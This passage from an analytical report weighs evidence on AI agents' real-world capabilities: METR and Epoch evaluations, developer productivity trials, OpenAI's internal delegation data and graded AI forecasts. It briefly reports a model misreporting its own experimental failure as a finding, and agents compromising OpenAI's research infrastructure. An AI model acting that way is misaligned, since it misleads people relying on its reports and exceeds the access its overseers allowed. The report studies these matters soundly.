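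According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design may reach METR's bar without its staff finding it useful, so the higher rating isn't evidence that a model produced a useful evaluation.

The models still weren't good enough at this task for METR's purposes, but they had clearly improved within a year. Two verbal ratings aren't enough to tell whether they improved as fast as they did at coding. Designing evaluations is also specialized work, closer to AI research than to most office jobs, so the result is more relevant to forecasts of automated AI research than to forecasts about accountants.

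In the other test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, but he said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

### Could AI do Epoch's work?

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and people graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task to a model.

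In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) reported results for six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly tied on the index.

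One mistake from the October tests shows why partial success can be worth little. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone relying on the report would have been misled unless they checked the experiment's setup. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

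Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In the November tests, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Hong and colleagues caution that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the job, because the points it misses may be the hardest. If an employee had submitted the work on any of those tasks, the employer would have sent it back for revision or rejected it.

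The finding that no model met the standard on any task may also understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models can do. It dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps doing this, models could do more and more of its work while still failing every task left on the list.

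If the October and November rounds are comparable, Claude Fable gained 17 points from one version to the next and GPT Astra gained none, although both were already near the top of the benchmark index. That doesn't look like steady growth, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

### Why checkable work might pull ahead

The usual explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs a reward. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In programming and mathematics, a program can score an attempt within seconds or minutes. A researcher who chooses a new research direction may not learn for months whether it was a good choice, and even then colleagues may disagree.

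If this explanation is right, the switch to reinforcement learning in 2024 should have sped up progress on checkable tasks more than on other work. Success rates in Mertens and colleagues' survey rose fairly slowly during this period, which fits that prediction. OpenAI also reported recently that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, which fits it too. Naam reads the data from inside OpenAI as also showing slower growth, but answering that question depends on records from workplaces.

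Models have also become better at work that a simple program can't verify, including designing evaluations and thousands of ordinary writing and planning tasks. Developers may have trained on some of that work directly, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement carried over from code and mathematics. Either way, progress isn't confined to checkable work, though it's still plausible that other work improves more slowly.

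AI companies could also get around the lack of automatic scoring by having one model judge another's work, but the judge would need to recognize good work reliably. METR's test with philosophical arguments is relevant here because a model that could rate arguments as well as people do could provide rewards for training in fields where no program can. Current models can't yet rate arguments that well, and their preference for their own work in Epoch's tests suggests that training with such a judge could reinforce their mistakes.

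### What would show that the gap is closing?

Scores on checkable and open-ended work are both rising, so the important question is whether the delay between them is shrinking. Researchers could test this directly using METR's two ways of scoring software. For one set of tasks, they could record when the best models first pass half according to a program, and when they first pass half according to expert reviewers. They could then repeat this at an 80% pass rate to see whether the delay is shorter.

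If AI reached the 50% mark with reviewers 12 months after reaching it with the checking program, but the delay at the 80% mark was only six months, the gap would be closing. If the delay grew from 12 months to 18, the gap would be widening. If it stayed at 12 months, METR's chart would be a usable guide to dependable software work, with a one-year lag. The same method would work for contracts or financial reports if researchers could find a part of the work that a program can check.

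METR could gather similar evidence by having its staff rate evaluation designs from people and from several generations of models, without knowing who or what produced each one. Epoch could keep counting the tasks it has retired and report what share of its original list models can do. Both methods depend on experts reading every result, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

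## What happens when AI agents do real jobs

METR first tested whether AI helps developers get more done in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

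The best models of the time could already do about half of METR's hour-long tasks. The two results are compatible because a time horizon compares an agent with someone new to a project, while these developers knew their own code very well.

The 19% figure was measured with tools that are long out of date. But the developers' mistake is still relevant, because many later figures about AI at work come from asking people how much time they save.

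### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned that they were unreliable.

For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed. Bowley objects to posts that cite the 18% as proof of a productivity boost.

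The trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and many were no longer willing to. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another developer completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

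A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial would show no saving.

Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any task took. If an agent needs an hour and the developer spends 50 minutes of it on something else, the task took 60 minutes of elapsed time but only 10 minutes of the developer's time. If the same task takes 40 minutes by hand, using AI took 50% longer by the first measure and 75% less time by the second.

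METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its figures suggest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, using values that deliberately favored AI, and estimated a 20% speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, but the February update calls the same data very weak evidence of how much. So AI probably went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up within a year, but the trial can't show how large the gain is.

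Other designs have their own problems. METR could assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which would stop developers from picking tasks to suit themselves, but even more people might refuse to join. It could instead give everyone the same tasks, but those would be less like the developers' own work.

METR (2026) also ran a survey in May 2026 that asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. The two can differ considerably. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand, the time saving looks enormous, but perhaps nobody would have spent ten hours on that dashboard. METR considers surveys a useful supplement but a flawed one, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

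### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

AI companies can study agents without persuading anyone to stop using them, because they have records of what their staff ask agents to do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier uses the record of each job to label it a success or failure, leaving out jobs whose outcome is unclear. OpenAI then groups the jobs by how long they would probably have taken a person.

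OpenAI published a second report in November, subtitled "The jagged frontier" because agents are much better at some research tasks than at others. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

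OpenAI's figures also show success rates by length of task. They don't include a 50% horizon like METR's, but the formula behind METR's chart gives a rough one. The calculation treats each band as a single length in the middle of the band (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's kind of curve through the two success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
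| Success without help, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's trend. At the pace in the table, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The two differ so much because the odds of success rose faster on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success against task length and widened the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons.

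These horizons are rough, and the 80% ones are less certain because they require extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the lower band. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which jobs agents handle well, success rates would rise even if the agents stayed the same, but the figures would understate the agents' improvement if researchers delegated more ambitious tasks within each band.

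OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs an occasional correction can still save a researcher most of a day, but forecasts of general-purpose agents usually assume that they work unsupervised.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value agents' help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If output depends only on the number of people and how productive each one is, the team's output would stay the same if agents made each remaining person 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. The choice is hypothetical, and losing colleagues harms a team in ways beyond lost hours. Even so, 1.7 is far below the speedup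 of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

In interviews, the same researchers complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

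### Is METR's chart 33 times too optimistic?

Ramez Naam thinks data like OpenAI's show that the best-known charts in AI are wrong. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when the comparison uses the best model available from any company on September 1.

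The horizon for that best model is 26.7 hours, so Naam must be estimating OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes and Google's at about nine. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's internal results with the estimated horizon of the same models. The larger ratios may partly reflect one company's lead over another.

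The long horizons in these comparisons are estimates, not METR's measurements, because METR's tests were saturated for much of 2026. The estimates convert models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index into hours, using the past relationship between scores and horizons. The conversion could be wrong for the newest models, and METR's 80% horizons were already in dispute.

The two sides also count human time differently. OpenAI estimates the time for research done inside the company, while METR timed newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on tasks from METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe people who know its systems as well as the maintainers know METR's code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors between one and three and a half hours. This alone would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to roughly between two and seven. OpenAI's classifier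 may have estimated times for a less experienced person, in which case the adjustment should be smaller.

METR removes tasks with broken instructions or faulty scoring, but in real work, researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, or change their minds halfway, and no agent could finish those tasks. If they make up 15% of the tasks OpenAI counts, leaving them out would raise the October success rates to 54% and 41%, and the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 34. Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens horizons at high success rates.

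Other differences inflate the internal figures. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably keep many of those they expect agents to fail. An AI classifier may also accept work that an expert would reject.

At 50% success, where the estimates are more reliable, METR's figure of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is 18 times the October horizon in the table. OpenAI's data cover whichever models its researchers were using, so this comparison isn't exact either. But the gap is large at both success rates, and differences in how METR and OpenAI count time could explain much of it, but not all. Agents doing a company's own work will probably manage much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests.

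Naam also argues that the gap is widening, and this matters more for forecasts. OpenAI's figures support that view at 80% success, but at 50% they show growth at roughly METR's pace. One plausible reason is that agents are getting better at the hard parts of long tasks while still failing some short tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as an unclear request. If so, METR's trend may predict reasonably well when agents will become useful with supervision, but give much too early a date for when they can work without it.

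Google has reached a more cautious conclusion than OpenAI about its own research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it with people still involved. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but on well-specified tasks. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's own index had Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

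### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Two benchmarks from late 2025 tested agents on paid work outside AI research, with very different results. The *Remote Labor Index*, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Judges assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on six projects, or 2.5%.

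OpenAI's *GDPval* covered 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared AI and human work on those tasks without knowing which was which. The reviewers rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

GDPval gave the model a clear request and the files it needed, and usually asked for a single document, presentation or spreadsheet. A freelance project might require several files in different formats that had to work together, and one corrupted video could make the whole job fail. Much of the gap between 2.5% and nearly half comes from how much of a job each benchmark includes. Both scores are over a year old and are weak evidence of how well current agents would do. The difference in design still matters, because a high score on GDPval shows that a model can produce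 many of the things professionals produce, which is a smaller achievement than taking over a client's whole project.

### Who uses agents, and how much

*How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the use of agents at OpenAI, where employees face few obstacles to using them. It reports that the median user in the research department produced 56 times as much output with Codex in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median user's output grew 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in legal. The company's lawyers, recruiters and finance staff switched to mostly using Codex around April 2026, later than its engineers but much more quickly.

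Other organizations are well behind. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) compares how much of people's output from OpenAI's products came from Codex rather than ChatGPT:

| Users | Share of output from Codex |
|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 99.8% |
| Outside organizations | 63% |
| Individuals | 16.5% |

These percentages measure tokens, the fragments of text that models produce, so they exaggerate how much people rely on agents. If someone gets 20 chat answers of 500 tokens each and gives an agent one job that produces 100,000 tokens, the agent accounts for 91% of the output. The share of people who use agents is more informative. Among active users of ChatGPT and Codex at outside organizations, almost nobody used Codex in August 2025, and about 17% did by June 2026. The Next Web reports that the figure for individuals is under 1%.

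OpenAI's employees and the outside organizations could use the same product, so a difference in the models is unlikely to explain much of this gap. OpenAI presents its own use as an example of how others might use agents once cost, access, training and willingness are no longer obstacles. The Next Web doubts that a company selling agents is representative, and notes that the research doesn't cover whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use them.

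Cost is a large obstacle on its own. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges developers, which comes to $600,000 over a 250-day working year. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices for its own models, but a law firm or a hospital has to buy them, and few employees are worth that much extra spending. Falling prices would help, though OpenAI's researchers have responded to better agents by using far more of them, and the median value of their daily use rose 62% in a single month.

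At these levels of use, even a large benefit to individuals would be hard to see in national statistics. The effect on the economy is roughly the share of workers who use agents, times the share of their work that agents help with, times the fraction of time saved on that work. Suppose 17% of all workers used agents for a quarter of their work and saved 20% of the time. The economy would need 0.17 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.85%, fewer hours for the same output. Normal variation in productivity growth could easily hide a change of that size spread over two years. The 17% is also a high estimate for all workers, because OpenAI's figure is a share of people who already use its products at work.

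Productivity statistics therefore can't yet show whether agents will transform work. Employment figures are even harder to interpret. A company whose staff become 20% faster can employ fewer people, but it can also produce more, lower its prices and win customers from a competitor, which may then cut jobs.

### Where the saved time goes

Saving time on one part of a job doesn't help much if another part can't keep up. In its September report, OpenAI expected that the research tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

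A laboratory's output can't exceed the capacity of its slowest stage. If a team's equipment can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number the team thinks of from ten to twenty, the team still tests ten, and its backlog grows by ten every month. The team may gain something by choosing the best ten, but only if it can tell which those are.

Better agents would remove some bottlenecks and leave others. At OpenAI, researchers used to wait for colleagues to help when an experiment wouldn't run. Agents proved good at giving this help, attendance at several teams' help sessions fell, and one team stopped holding them. But a more capable agent can't make cells grow faster or create more chips for experiments. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had much more computing power than before, so agents may explain only part of the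 increase.

Narayanan adds that a field's progress can slow even as everyone in it becomes more productive. By most measures, this has happened in science. AI could make it worse if researchers rely on the same few models and end up with similar ideas. Narayanan sees a comparable problem in software, where it remains unclear whether faster releases have left users better off.

Checking takes time too, and the need for it grows with the amount agents produce. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. If a researcher spent five minutes checking each of those hours, checking would take nearly four hours a day. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results on October 6, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It could publish formal versions of many of the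 proofs, which a computer can check, but there is no equivalent for a marketing plan or a diagnosis.

More reliable agents would need less checking, but only once people had reason to trust them. An employer who can't tell which 5% of an agent's work is wrong has to check all of it or accept the errors. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 95% might therefore reduce checking only a little at first. The larger reduction would come when the employer felt able to check only a sample. Better agents may also need to show their work in a form people can check quickly.

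Many of the failures that a benchmark would never reveal come from missing context. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions, whereas a real request may depend on a conversation the agent never saw or on a customer's unwritten preferences. Agents that can search a company's files and messages will find more of this context themselves, and they can ask when something is unclear, but they can't look up what nobody wrote down. Companies could help by recording more of their decisions, though this adds work for people before it saves any.

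Better agents would affect reorganization less directly than the other obstacles. A company has to settle which decisions an agent may make, who answers for its mistakes and what the staff should do with the hours they save. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades in much of the economy. The lawyers and recruiters at OpenAI changed their habits in months, which suggests that individuals can adapt quickly when a product suits their work. But OpenAI had unusual reasons to move fast, and switching tools is easier than redesigning a department.

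More capable agents can make companies slower to hand over control. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. In August, it confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers moved much of their computing power to other models while they waited.

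## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Since March 2025, forecasters have published many dated predictions about AI agents, and enough time has passed to grade some of them.

### How to grade a forecast

A forecast can be graded only if it has a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. The prediction that agents will soon be much better has neither. A forecast such as "METR's best measured 50% horizon will exceed 24 hours at the end of 2026" can be graded, though people could still dispute the result if METR changes its tasks during the year.

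A forecast that is a single number can be scored by its distance from the result. For time horizons, it makes sense to measure that distance in doublings, log₂(result / forecast). If the result is 40 hours, forecasts of 20 and 80 hours are each off by one doubling.

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability p. It equals (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming it is certain. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scores to compare their curves with METR's formula.

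Forecasts also need to be compared with a simple extension of the past trend. Anyone can do well that way when growth is steady, so a forecaster adds information only by doing better.

A forecaster can easily be right about AI's benchmark results and wrong about its effects in the world. Benchmark results are available within weeks of a model's release, while effects on jobs or productivity can take years to appear, and both also change for many other reasons.

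### Forecasts of the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to forecast a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Those dates are still ahead, but progress has been faster than the trend implied. A doubling every seven months from one hour in February 2025 gives eight hours by November 2026, whereas METR's figure for that month was about 40 hours. A one-month horizon is only two doublings away, so growth would have to slow to about one doubling a year to delay it until the end of 2028.

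Most of the long tasks have only estimated human times, so it is hard to rule out that the 40-hour figure is five times too long. If it is, the forecast is exactly on course. Kwa and colleagues did better with their alternative forecast, which was based only on models from 2024 and 2025. It put the one-month horizon around the start of 2027, and at the recent pace agents will reach it in mid-2027.

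In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) backtested the older trend by making the forecast someone could have made in late February 2025. They fitted a line to the leading models released before then and compared it with the eight leading models METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all eight would land above the line once in 256 tries. The errors aren't independent, since the models faced the same tasks and built on one another, but such a large and consistent gap is unlikely to be noise. METR's change of tasks in November can't explain the gap, because all the models in this test came out by April 2026.

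Malo and colleagues also extended a faster trend, fitted to models released since 2023, and projected a work-week horizon around December 2026. METR reported a work-week horizon on November 20. This was a good prediction, made without horizon measurements for any model released after April. The slower trend since 2019 would have put the work-week horizon in November 2027. The faster trend puts the one-month horizon around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. That range reflects only their choice of models, and it would be wider if it allowed for errors in METR's tasks.

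People who adjusted the trend using their own judgment had mixed results. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had thought agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

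Horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, but Greenblatt suspected that this pace reflected a one-time jump and expected them to double every 170 days from then on. Instead, on METR's revised tasks, the horizon continued to double about every 135 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Greenblatt also gave about a 25% chance that agents would have an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028. Malo and colleagues report an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the best model METR had measured by April 2026. That horizon would have to double about every 110 days to reach one month by the start of 2028, which is roughly METR's latest estimate of the pace for 50% horizons.

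Ajeya Cotra made two forecasts for the end of 2026. In January, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The November measurement, "about a work week", is right at the top of that range. Results should fall inside such a range six times in ten, but the measurement is too imprecise to show whether this one did. The shared timing bias that ErnestScribbler considered would allow anything from 17 to 92 hours.

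In March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra decided that the January forecast had been much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. So far, the revision looks worse than the original:

| Forecast | Made in | 50% horizon expected | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' seven-month trend | March 2025 | 8 hours in November 2026 | 2.3 doublings too low |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | 15 or 24 hours in November 2026, depending on METR's estimate for GPT-5 | 1.4 or 0.7 doublings too low |
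| Long-run trend, starting from Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | Just under 20 hours at the end of 2026 | Just over 1 doubling too low |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 0.7 doublings too low |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | At least 1.3 doublings too high |

Cotra's January forecast was more accurate than the simple trend. The March guess could still prove more accurate than it looks, because it was for tasks like those in METR's old suite, and Cotra had warned that METR might be unable to measure such a long horizon. Still, Greenblatt and Cotra both seem to have revised their forecasts too far after a notable new model, in opposite directions. A single model's measured horizon is noisy, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was especially uncertain, so it was poor grounds for a large revision.

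### AI 2027 against its own timetable

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave dated figures for benchmarks, revenue and much else, so readers could check the scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expressed the results as a pace relative to the scenario. If the scenario puts an event at 12 months and it takes 18, the pace is 12/18, or 67%.

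The scenario's writers found that progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in a preliminary update in July 2026 they raised that to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally, rather than grouping predictions by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for 2025, but they considered this a worse guide. They graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and result.

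The overall figure combines some very different results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The accuracy of the project's time-horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the forecast. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph the project originally shared, which contained an error. In August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, tdko pointed out that this graph showed a horizon of four hours by the end of the year. A member of the project replied that the curve was a simplified version of the model, but accepted that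 it was reasonable to judge the project by it. The horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 was still below the four hours the graph showed for the end of 2025. Most readers saw only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer measure of the forecast they received.

The scenario was also faster than its authors' median forecasts, which they explained in November 2025 were somewhat later than 2027, their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still give a 60% chance that AGI will arrive later. Progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace therefore doesn't by itself show that they were overconfident.

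In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the transition to take somewhat longer because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow.

AI's effect on the speed of AI research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, but by November 2026 it seemed to be ahead. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimates for Anthropic were right, AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario didn't reach until five months later. The effect may have grown very quickly in 2026, or the earlier and later estimates may be too unreliable to compare.

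### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expect within six months will take six to 18 months.

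Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
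| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the first two questions, Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel. Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Many forecasters assumed a pace between the old one and the new one, but the new pace continued.

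The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI released an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

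The forecasts did underestimate progress, but the choice of questions makes the underestimates look more universal than they were. Todd, having also answered some of the questions, concentrated on those, and several concern mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and progress has been fastest. The forecasts also aren't independent tests, because a single surprise, the lasting effect of reinforcement learning, could have made them all too low.

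Comparing forecasts with results before their deadlines also creates a bias, because underestimates show up first. In October, AI could already have passed a forecast for the end of 2026, showing that it was too low, but a forecast that AI had not yet reached could still prove correct. Four of the five rows in the table had deadlines still to come.

Another survey, from 2025, gave more mixed results. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the best model reached 81%. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. So forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress on benchmarks, even in programming.

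### Forecasts of what AI would do in the world

Revenue has beaten most expectations, though it doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together by the end of 2026, however, may prove too high.

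Forecasts have instead overestimated the length of tasks agents can handle at work. Naam compared the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* with the ones implied by internal records at OpenAI and Google, and found that the scenario's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long. Those ratios are too high if the companies' figures are based on how long tasks take people who know the work, because METR timed newcomers. The comparison also tests the scenario against workplace tasks, although its curve was for tasks like METR's. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no workplace data in 2025, and calls many of their predictions "stunningly accurate".

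Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on national economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. Malo and colleagues report that US software publishing, the industry where agents are most capable, employed 652,900 people in August 2026, less than 2% below its peak in November 2022. The forecasters were right, but they deserve little credit, because assuming no change would have been just as accurate.

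A dated forecast of a change would be a harder test, and Malo and colleagues provide one for the idea that companies will use agents to build software instead of buying it. In a 2026 survey, 18.6% of developers who build software for their own organizations said they were replacing a paid supplier. They propose checking whether that share has risen by 2028, and whether the most exposed suppliers are under pressure on prices or sales by 2031. If agents keep improving and neither happens, Malo and colleagues will consider the strong version of their warning wrong.

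Anthropic made a bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a skeptical view of the prediction and tries to make it testable. The period isn't over, and AI's results in mathematics arguably meet Anthropic's standard. There is much less evidence for most other disciplines, and Newsroom America reports that METR's November tests still found models weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Anthropic's prediction was probably too early, as Todd's rule about company leaders would suggest.

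### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

No group has published its changes of mind as regularly as the AI Futures Project. These are the main dates given by two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
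| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In less than a year, Kokotajlo went from expecting an automated coder in late 2029 to expecting a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

Good forecasters change their forecasts when they learn something new, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. If Kokotajlo had known in January that the date would probably be earlier by spring, he should have moved it then. The project's dates moved earlier three times during 2026, but three moves are too few to establish a bias, and the dates had previously moved later.

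*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons for the change in Kokotajlo's forecast in April. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half, and that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three.

If we simplify the project's model by assuming steady doubling, these two changes account for almost the whole shift. The faster doubling shortens the wait from about 43 months to 31. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which cuts another six months and brings the date to about May 2028.

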